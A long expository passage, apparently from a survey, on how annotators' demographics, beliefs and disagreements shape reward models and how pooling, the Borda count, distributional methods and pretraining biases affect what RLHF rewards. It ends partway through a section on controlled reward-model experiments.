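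Adding layers for the annotators' real groups didn't help the model. For women, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs to 100, was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 with layers for random groups. None of the differences for any group was statistically significant.

However, the baseline already had about 20 labels from each person, so this test shows only that group membership adds little once a developer has labels from the individual. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for people whose labels were not in the training data. They combined five datasets, including POPQUORN and DICES, for a total of 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. They then gave Llama 3 8B the type of output layer that reward models have and fine-tuned it on either the text alone or the text plus information about the annotator.

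For annotators in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education to the text improved predictions a little. Adding each annotator's identification number instead improved them much more, and adding the demographics as well made no substantial difference. For new annotators, demographics gave a negligible improvement over the text alone.

The researchers found that demographics had seemed to help with familiar annotators mostly because the traits singled out individuals. Nearly all of the improvement came from people whose combination of traits nobody else in the test data shared, and there was no consistent gain for common combinations. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women.

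Since the 2025 study used the same data in which other researchers had found group differences, the two kinds of result are compatible. A shift of 0.3 points in a group's average seldom changes which of five ratings is most likely, so a model can gain almost nothing from knowing the group even when the shift is real. The prediction tests therefore show that a developer can't predict a particular person's choices from a demographic form, not that group differences are absent. Chen and colleagues likewise found that adding demographics and experience with AI to a pooled model made it slightly less accurate on PRISM.

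Group membership may matter more when the text is about the group. Both papers cite Goyal and colleagues (2022), who found that LGBTQ annotators tend to rate homophobic content as more toxic. Broad datasets contain few such texts, so averages over thousands of unrelated comments could hide the effect.

### Whether beliefs predict better

If demographics only weakly indicate what people think, it might be better to ask them directly. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 posts for offensiveness, then answer questions about their attitudes and identity. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, such as a complaint that there is no white history month. The table shows which answers were associated with higher or lower offensiveness ratings for those five posts.

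| Characteristic of the annotator | Association with offensiveness rating | Approximate share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Believes hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Values the freedom to offend | r = −0.39 | 16% |
| Politically conservative | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Woman rather than man | d = 0.32 | 2% |
| Black rather than White | d = 0.30 | 1% |

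Here r is a correlation and d is the gap between two groups in standard deviations. The last column makes them comparable by squaring the correlations and converting the gaps to the same scale, using the size of each group. The figure for race is low partly because only 13% of participants were Black, but it would still be only about 2% if the groups were equal in size. The shares can't be added together because the characteristics overlap.

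Beliefs predict these ratings better than identity does, partly because the questions were so close in content to the posts. Denying that racial inequality exists comes close to saying that a post making light of it is inoffensive. In a second study, with 173 people, 571 posts and only one question per attitude, the associations with beliefs were weaker but remained. For the anti-Black posts, Sap and colleagues list no association with race, gender or politics that came near significance.

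The same annotator can also be lenient about one kind of text and strict about another. Conservatives rated anti-Black posts less harshly than other annotators did, but rated harmless posts in African American English more harshly. Filtering annotators by overall severity would miss this.

Broad moral values predict ratings less well. Davani and colleagues gave their 4,309 participants the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures six concerns, including care for others and purity. People who scored one point above their country's average on care, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The same difference in purity scores was associated with a 0.05-point increase. Even if care scores had a standard deviation of a full point, they would account for only about 1% of the variance in ratings, so most of the 39.5% that lies between individuals remains unexplained.

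In Davani and colleagues' study, the estimated effect of a country's average care score (0.27) was larger than the effect of personal values, but with 21 countries it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero (p = 0.087). They still conclude that personal values matter more than the country's average, because only the personal effect was statistically significant.

Using the same data, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024, *D3CODE*) grouped participants into eight regions and, separately, into six clusters based on moral values, then checked whether people agreed more within a group than across groups. Agreement was significantly higher within the group for six of the eight regions but only one of the six moral clusters, and that cluster's reliability score was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Knowing that someone values loyalty or authority therefore does little to predict which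 comments they will find offensive.

The useful distinction, then, may be between specific and general information, rather than between beliefs and demographics. This fits a study of sexism labels by Jiang and colleagues (2024), which, according to Orlikowski and colleagues, found that attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics. It also fits PRISM, in which people's requests for shorter answers matched their ratings better than their abstract priorities did.

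### How the sample changes the winner

Even a small difference between groups can affect a decision that developers base on combined ratings. Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 language models by how often each beat the others in participants' ratings. When they repeatedly drew 100 people at random, each of the ten best models came first about equally often. Rankings also varied with participants' location. PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, one Llama model fell seven in Asia, and one Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts are probably noise, since rankings from samples of 100 people were already unstable.

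People's backgrounds also affected what they asked. Older participants talked about elections and travel more than younger ones, and women and non-binary people talked about gender more than men. The researchers tested associations between identity and topic, and 11% were significant at a level where chance alone would produce 1%. Topics affect the ranking because some models did well on controversial subjects and badly on ordinary requests, or the reverse. A different pool of annotators would therefore give a reward model different prompts as well as different choices.

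The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative US sample, as well as samples of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. For each sample, they selected the model with the highest average rating and calculated how satisfied the whole population, and the people outside the favoured demographic group, would be with it. They did the same for the UK.

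Larger samples generally chose better. In the US, a sample of men gave worse results for the population as a whole than a mixed sample of the same size. A sample of white people gave slightly better average results for the whole population than a representative one, but worse results for everyone who wasn't white. The average may have been higher because most of the US sample is white, so an all-white group finds the majority's favourite more reliably.

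When US participants saw the most popular model beside three others, they gave it the top rating at most 45% of the time. That beats the 25% expected by chance, but a majority still preferred another answer. Even a perfectly representative group can therefore choose something most of its members would not have picked for themselves. The experiment compared finished models, so it doesn't show how a reward model trained on each sample would behave.

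### Models that label in place of people

Developers might hope to avoid the problem by using a language model as the annotator, or to solve it by telling the model whom to imitate. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models on ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, using human ratings from three of the datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues had combined. For each text, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings from each demographic group.

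When given no description of an annotator, the models came closest to White and college-educated people. In instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, the gap between the fit to White and to Black annotators equaled moving about a fifth of the model's probability one step along the rating scale. Fewer Black annotators rated each text, which makes their ratings harder to match. When the researchers corrected for this, the gap shrank, but instruction-tuned models still fit White annotators better than Black annotators.

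Telling a model to answer as a member of a group often made the fit worse. The table shows results for offensiveness, converted to points on the five-point scale. The middle column shows how far the group's actual average was from the overall average, and the last column shows how far instruction-tuned models' ratings moved when the prompt named the group.

| Group named in the prompt | Real difference from the overall average | Change in the models' ratings |
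|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |

Women's ratings hardly differed from the average, but the models' ratings shifted as if women were much more easily offended. For Black annotators, the models' ratings shifted in the right direction but too far. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt brings out a stereotype of the group rather than its judgments. This is a version of the ecological fallacy in which even the group average is wrong.

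Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, are less worried. They collected 75,223 labels from three now-dated models and checked how often they matched individual annotators' labels in four datasets. The models' probability of agreeing with an annotator ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55 across groups. The models matched white annotators more often on POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness tasks, but matched non-white annotators more often on a toxicity task. How much people disagreed with one another about a text was by far the best predictor of whether a model would agree with any one of them.

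The two papers disagree less about the facts than about their importance. Both find a slight lean towards white annotators on POPQUORN, and Brown and colleagues are right that it is small compared with the disagreement between individuals.

A small bias matters more when one model labels a whole dataset than when a mixed group of people does, because the model's bias affects every label, while the people make different errors.

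### What a representative pool secures

If the annotator pool matches the population, the average choice in the data is more likely to resemble the one the population would have made, given the same prompts and responses. PRISM suggests that this protects people who would otherwise be left out, provided the sample is large enough. But the match holds only for the traits the developer recruited on. Quotas for age, sex and race don't guarantee the right mix of opinions on free speech or racism, and those opinions predicted offensiveness ratings much better in Sap and colleagues' study. Screening a representative pool for agreement with researchers may also remove some of the people the developer set out to include.

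A reward model learns from annotators' choices rather than their stated values, even when the pool has the right mix of opinions. In PRISM, choices and stated values were only modestly linked. On Chen and colleagues' most favourable estimate, replacing one pool with another that placed factuality half a standard deviation higher among its priorities would raise the weight on factuality by only about half a rating point.

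Surveys also tend to leave out the decision an annotator has to make. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* gives the example of a user who feels tired, has trouble concentrating and asks why. A response can be accurate about the possible causes, refer the user to a doctor or calm their fears, and an annotator's choice depends on which of these they put first. A whole population might endorse all three in a survey, but a representative sample of that population would still have to rank them, and might rank them differently for tiredness than for chest pain. To find out whether the reward model had learned the population's stated values, the developer would need to ask the same people how they would rank the three in such cases and compare their answers with the model's scores.

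## What pooling keeps and what it cancels

Two annotators may rank accuracy, caution and comfort differently for the same tired user, but the developer usually trains one reward model on both sets of choices, as if one person had made them all. The gap between two responses' scores then reflects the share of annotators who chose each one. It doesn't identify those annotators, and it gives little or no information about how much the choice mattered to them.

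### Vote shares and strength of preference

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B. Sixty slightly prefer A and would be 1 point better off with it. The other 40 strongly prefer B and would be 5 points worse off with A. If everyone always picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the fitted gap is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41,

so the reward model favours A. But the average effect of giving people A instead of B is

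0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4,

so the group would be better off with B by 1.4 points per person. If the 40 stood to lose 500 points each instead of 5, the fitted score would be exactly the same. (The welfare sum assumes that a point means the same for everyone, which many economists dispute.)

This result depends on annotators who never hesitate. If they chose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, the 60 would pick A only 73% of the time, while the 40 would pick B 99% of the time. A would then get 44% of the votes and the reward model would favour B. Hesitation therefore conveys some information about strength of preference, but only up to a point, because someone who already picks B 99% of the time can hardly pick it more often. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give a similar example in *The Sign Estimator* with a 70/30 split, where the reward model favours the majority's response even when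 annotators hesitate, however much the minority loses.

They also derive a more general result, which assumes that preferences are linear and differences between responses are normally distributed. The pooled weights are then proportional to a weighted average of individuals' weights. Each person counts in proportion to how variable their choices are, so people with firm preferences count least.

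In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) compare pooling to a developer answering each query by copying the choice of a randomly drawn annotator. Everyone fares the same on average under either method if the model chooses between two responses with the probabilities its scores imply and faces the same mix of queries as in training.

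### Shared habits and contested values

A second example has two features, length and a reference to religious faith. All 100 annotators give length a weight of 0.5. Sixty give faith a weight of +1 and 40 give it −1.

When two responses differ only in length, by one unit, everyone picks the longer one 62% of the time, and the reward model recovers the full weight of 0.5. When they differ only in faith, the 60 pick the religious response 73% of the time and the 40 pick it 27% of the time. Together they choose it in 55% of comparisons, so the fitted weight is ln(0.546/0.454), or about 0.19.

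Each of these annotators cares twice as much about faith as about length, but the reward model weights length more than twice as heavily as faith.

Most of this is ordinary averaging, since the mean of the individual weights on faith is only 0.2. The Bradley-Terry model adds a further loss when people care more:

| Weights of the 60 and the 40 | Average weight | Weight after pooling |
|---|---|---|
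| +1 and −1 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| +3 and −3 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| +10 and −10 | 2.0 | 0.41 |

With a 60/40 split, the pooled weight cannot exceed 0.41, the figure from the first example. A weight that everyone shares has no such limit, so if everyone gave length a weight of 3, the reward model would learn 3.

Shared habits of choice therefore survive pooling, while contested values fade. The habits that survive include shared mistakes, such as taking padding for information.

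PRISM fits this pattern, since most participants leaned towards longer replies but disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values. It doesn't prove the point, because the replies seldom differed in values, and length would probably have had the most influence even without pooling.

Pooling preserves a value that nearly everyone shares as well as it preserves a preference for length, which may be why rejecting cruelty ranked so high among the principles inferred from HH-RLHF. Pooling weakens contested values less if the prompt reveals which group the user belongs to. If religious users mention their faith when they ask for comfort, a reward model can learn to favour religious replies to those prompts.

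### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is one example, and the labelling instructions or the annotator's mood could be others.

In one hypothetical example, a chatbot helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to score answers that mention the grants lower, which is slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who need a grant to afford college.

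Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of responses equally likely to come up, a reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from an old voting rule:

BC(a) = average over responses b of P(a chosen over b).

The count is simply how often a response wins against the others on offer. This can favour a response that few people want. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrate it with three equally large groups who rate summaries of different lengths:

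| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average rating | Wins if people hesitate | Wins if they never do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% | 41.7% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% | 66.7% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% | 41.7% |

The medium summary has the lowest average rating, but it wins most often because two of the three groups prefer it to either alternative. Its lead is tiny under the Bradley-Terry model, which Shirali and colleagues assume, because people in that model sometimes choose the summary they rate lower. The lead would be large if people always chose the summary they rate higher.

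The ranking also depends on which responses the developer samples. In another of their examples, response 1 has an average rating of 4.5 and response 2 has 5. The reward model correctly ranks response 2 first when a third response makes up 2% of the sample. At 4%, it ranks response 1 first, even though no one's preferences have changed. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount.

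The Borda count and the average often agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that they produce the same ranking if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and that distribution has no unusual gaps. These conditions are plausible for random slips but fail for Pell Grants, where opinions differ far more about the response that mentions them than about the one that doesn't.

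Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone. But they don't treat the average as obviously right, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport. An annotator who wants response A to win, and sees B as its main rival, can help A by choosing response C over B even though they think C is worse.

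### How much welfare pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how large the loss can get. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the average utility that was possible.

In their model, each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1. People choose as in the Bradley-Terry model, but with the gap in utility multiplied by β, so a higher β means less hesitation. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

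(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

When β is 1, someone who gives one response the highest possible utility and the other the lowest picks the better one 73% of the time. The bound is then 1.08, so a method could guarantee at most about 92% of the achievable average. When β is 5, the same person picks the better one 99% of the time, but the bound rises to 2.53 and the guarantee falls to 39%. More decisive annotators lower the guarantee because their choices reveal less about how much they care.

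Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this bound. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of ordinary RLHF is at least about twice as large when β is high. For an upper limit, they could prove only that it grows no faster than β². Alipour and Goyal (2026) have since shown in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that RLHF's distortion never exceeds twice the formula above.

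That reassuring result applies only when there is no limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point. With a limit on the KL divergence, Gölz and colleagues find that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the developer samples the paired responses in a correlated way, the distortion may be unbounded even at a fixed β.

These are worst cases, and the populations that produce them may be rare. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences for 2,387 Community Alignment annotators and for people in three other datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. On Community Alignment, pooled RLHF left some annotators worse off than if the model had chosen at random, but so did the policy that maximised average welfare. A single policy for everyone may therefore make some people lose out even when the developer knows exactly what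 each person wants.

The worst case, a small minority with intense preferences against a nearly indifferent majority, was not found in any of the four datasets. That is encouraging, but how much people cared was inferred from how consistently they chose. This method would underestimate how much an annotator cares if they have a lot at stake and struggle to decide.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids part of the problem by letting the model respond differently to different groups. Its method achieves the same bound for every group listed in advance, even if the groups overlap, and still needs only one comparison per person. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

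In the first example above, such a method could give A to the 60 and B to the 40, so everyone would get their favourite. But the developer would have to know who preferred A and who preferred B. Brodkey and colleagues show that the old bound still applies if group membership is unrelated to preferences, and on PRISM, personal information barely improved predictions of people's choices.

### What annotators disagree about

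Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreements in two datasets that recorded each annotator's answer. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By that definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

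The researchers then read samples of these pairs and looked for the causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
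| Whether a request is safe to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most disagreements, and that over 75% involve things like detail, complexity or how to interpret an unclear request. Most of these reflect taste rather than moral or political values. Safety and refusals come up fairly often in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, but hardly at all in HelpSteer2.

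The researchers inferred these causes from the text without asking the annotators, and their own labels agreed only moderately. In one of their examples, one response is 356 words long and the other is 53, so length is the obvious explanation, but it may be wrong.

Length can be a shared habit even though it is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, because people can disagree about a pair even when their weights are the same. In the second example, all 100 annotators had the same weight on length, and two of them would still choose differently 47% of the time when one response was a unit longer.

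### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues next trained reward models from Llama 3 8B. One version was trained on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every annotator's label. For MultiPref, the table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher when tested on new pairs.

| Test pairs | Trained on majority choices | Trained on every label |
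|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66% | 58% |
| Annotators diverged | 80% | 66% |
| Annotators had strong preferences both ways | 82% | 69% |

Both models were about as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones, and slightly more confident when annotators on both sides felt strongly. On HelpSteer2, confidence was only three or four percentage points lower on contested pairs.

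The model trained on majority labels was overconfident on MultiPref. Its average confidence was 76%, but it matched only 66% of individual annotators' choices. For the model trained on every label, both figures were about 65%, so using all the labels seems to correct the overconfidence on average.

Pooling doesn't help the model distinguish contested pairs from uncontested ones. When four annotators split three to one or two to two, the model's confidence is 66%, which is reasonable. When nobody opposed the majority, its confidence is still only 67%, though it should be much higher.

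The model has to infer the split on a new pair from features of the text. Contested pairs may often differ a lot in length or format, and these features have enough shared weight to produce a large score gap. That would explain why the models scored ties as close and contested pairs as clear wins.

AI judges have a similar problem. On MultiPref, a language model judge declared a winner in 74% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. When annotators disagreed over whether to comply with a request, the judge favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer who replaced annotators with such a judge would lose the evidence of disagreement before training begins.

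### Reward models that keep disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. In one version, the scores for a response follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that people disagree about should get a large σ.

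They tested this on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged helpfulness in one half of the data and harmlessness in the other. The reward model didn't know which half a comparison came from. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from the spread of scores within each response. The share was 89% when they trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% on the harmlessness data alone, and 53% on both. So the method detected that the combined data mixed two standards.

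The researchers also tested this method on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The distributional models did slightly worse, at 30.5% and 32.1%, when answers were ranked by average score. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of each distribution instead lowered the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two points.

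The improvement came from penalising answers whose scores varied widely, which is sensible when the disagreement is about harm. But the same rule would penalise a religious reply to a grieving user if annotators were split over religion.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared how well several methods separated contested pairs from agreed ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

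| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Bell curves, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Bell curves, trained on strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Predicted share of each score from 1 to 5 | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.65 |

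The original distributional method detected some disagreement but became much worse at predicting choices. The researchers' version avoided this by also using ties and the difference between "slightly" and "significantly" better, details that most developers discard before training. Even the best AUROC, 0.65, is modest. A developer could use a method with that score to select pairs for review, but not to decide which are contested.

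Comparisons alone don't determine how wide the distributions are. Means 0.25 apart with a combined standard deviation of 1 produce a 60/40 split, and so do means 2.5 apart with a combined standard deviation of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse labels of each response's quality.

A bell curve also can't represent two opposed groups. If half the annotators give a response 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, the curve centres on 3, a score nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that ratings in HelpSteer2 often form such clusters, and trains a reward model whose predictions can have several peaks. Predictions with several peaks were more common for responses that people disagreed about.

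*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains a set of reward models so that the share of models scoring one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In the second example, ten models would be enough. All ten would give length a weight of 0.5, while six would score religious replies higher and four would score them lower. The method works without identifying the annotators, and a small set of models can match the splits closely. But the developer still has to decide which model to follow when a user asks a question.

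When a dataset has only one label per pair, developers can try to estimate the disagreement. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 70B to judge each training pair ten times, then trained the reward model to score the two responses further apart where the ten judgments agreed. They tested it on 150 pairs for which three people had estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each response. On questions with several good answers, the model's correlation with these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On questions with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80.

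The gain is small, and the estimates are guesses about what other people would choose. Ten answers from one language model also show only how uncertain the model is, which may have little to do with how divided people are.

Adjusting a finished model's confidence takes less work than retraining it. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) compares two models that grade the severity of cyberbullying, one trained on the full spread of annotators' labels and the other trained on majority labels and adjusted afterwards. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, shrinking every score gap by the same factor could correct average overconfidence, but it would leave the order of the gaps unchanged, so the model would be no better at telling contested pairs from those annotators agree on.

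### Separating values from error

Whether a developer should preserve a disagreement depends on what caused it. If annotators want the same thing but some make mistakes, pooling averages the mistakes out, as it should. If they want different things, pooling settles the dispute by vote share, usually without anyone deciding that it should.

A split vote among a few annotators is poor evidence of whether they hold different values or one of them made a mistake. Suppose every annotator would prefer the same response on reflection, but each independently picks the wrong one 20% of the time. Three annotators would still split on 48% of pairs. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that a two-to-one split in its own data could mean that one person misread the post. It recommends larger pools and information about annotators' backgrounds.

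Several choices from the same person are more informative than many choices from strangers. In the second example, a divided group favoured the religious response in 55% of choices. A group in which everyone leaned slightly towards that response would produce the same figure. But if each person judged two such pairs, members of the divided group would choose the same way both times in 61% of cases, compared with 50% in the other group. Shirali and colleagues prove that the average preference can't be learned from anonymous data, and show that a second comparison from the same annotator is enough for a partial correction.

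Consistency rules out random error only, since an annotator who always misunderstands the instructions will be perfectly consistent.

*PEBS* (2026) points out that annotators use rating scales differently, which also accounts for some of their apparent disagreement. In HelpSteer2, annotators scored each response separately, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues treated a two-point gap as a significant preference. A cautious scorer may therefore appear to have weaker preferences than a generous one with the same opinions.

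Changing the task can help identify systematic causes of a split. If the split disappears when the developer clarifies an ambiguous request, people were probably answering different questions. If it disappears when annotators see a fact they had missed, an error probably caused it. OpenAI's researchers agreed much more often on comparisons they had discussed, although some of them may have just given way. A split is much more likely to be about values if it persists after these checks and matches what people say they believe.

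Errors in the responses need a different check, because the majority may have missed them. One HelpSteer2 prompt asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a multiplicative group. One response recommended Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other recommended the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither algorithm finds a generator by itself. Annotators disagreed about which response was better, but the developer could have learned more from a mathematician than from any number of extra votes.

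## What training adds to the annotators' choices

Even a developer who could separate annotators' values from their errors would not know exactly what the reward model will reward. A reward model starts as a language model trained on a large amount of text, so it has leanings before it learns from any comparisons. The developer then trains a second language model to get the highest score it can from the reward model, which can turn a slight preference among annotators into a strong habit in that second model.

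### Scoring every one-word answer

One way to find out what a reward model favours is to score every possible answer to a question. This is impractical for answers of normal length, but *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) does it for answers one token long. A token is a word, part of a word or symbol from a language model's fixed vocabulary. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked every token by its score as the answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. A model's scores can be compared fairly because every token answers the same prompt.

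The search covered ten open reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public test. The rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer. One small Gemma-based model gave its top scores to words such as "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". Its lowest scores went to slurs, "Hitler" and words for murder and rape, but also to "pathologist".

The reward models also tended to give low scores to terms for groups of people, including "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews". Christian and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training for harmlessness. Hateful text often names these groups, so a reward model that learns to penalise the hatred may also penalise the names. Annotators could produce this result without being prejudiced against the groups.

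### "Freedom" and "Love"

One developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data but started from different base models. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was part of a pattern, using lists of words that psychologists had compiled for two broad concerns. Agency is about achieving one's own goals, and its list includes "success", "skills" and "freedom". Communion is about relationships, and its list includes "love", "friends" and "family". The researchers put 54 versions of the question to ten reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

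When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

The Llama-based models favoured agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models, and five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models.

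The reversal is a useful check because a reward model that simply gave high scores to certain words would rank them highly as both the best and the worst thing. Something like this seems to have happened with a second list, of moral words. Gemma-based models ranked words for loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did under both framings of the question, which is weak evidence of a difference in values. Of the five moral concerns on the list, only care clearly reversed with the question.

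Ten models is a small sample, and the models in the two groups also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion. The researchers therefore examined the base models and trained their own reward models.

### Treating the difference between two language models as a reward

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so the researchers could rank the same words without a reward model. The probabilities from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B showed the same split between agency and communion. The split appeared both in the versions Meta and Google had tuned to follow instructions and in the versions trained only to predict text.

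The mathematics of RLHF offers another way to compare two language models. If training balances the reward model's score perfectly against the penalty β for moving away from the starting model, the trained model's probabilities are

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes them add up to 1. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Solving for the score gives

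r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) is the constant for each prompt that the comparisons leave undetermined. The formula still works if π never came from π_ref. For any two language models, it gives the reward that would turn the first into the second, which the researchers call an implicit reward.

Suppose that Gemma answers "Freedom" with probability 0.1 and Llama with probability 0.4. If β is 1 and we ignore the constant, the implicit reward for turning Gemma into Llama is log 4, or 1.39. But a junk token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gets log 1,000, or 6.9, even though neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted each difference by the average of the two probabilities, p and q:

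score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

"Freedom" now scores 0.35 and the junk token almost zero. To test the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, then compared it with the original. Those ten words ranked highest.

In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of the 85,517 tokens the two models share, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of seven Llama models with three Gemma models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so a difference in size between the two groups of reward models can't explain the pattern. The gap between the two words generally grew with model size.

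The bias most likely comes from pretraining, as the paper's title claims, because the split also appears in versions of the models without instruction tuning. But the results don't fully establish this. The reward models and the 21 pairings all used instruction-tuned versions, which the companies had already trained further, and that training may have strengthened the split.

The base model also affects the result a second time through the starting model, π_ref in the formula, which developers often take from the same family. If the starting model is ten times as likely to write "love" as "freedom", the reward for "freedom" has to be higher by β · log 10, or about 2.3β, before the trained model writes both equally often.

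### How much preference data it takes to narrow the gap

For the controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and data. One pair trained on about 77,000 comparisons, which each model went through twice. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of each model and searched its full vocabulary using the "greatest thing ever" question.

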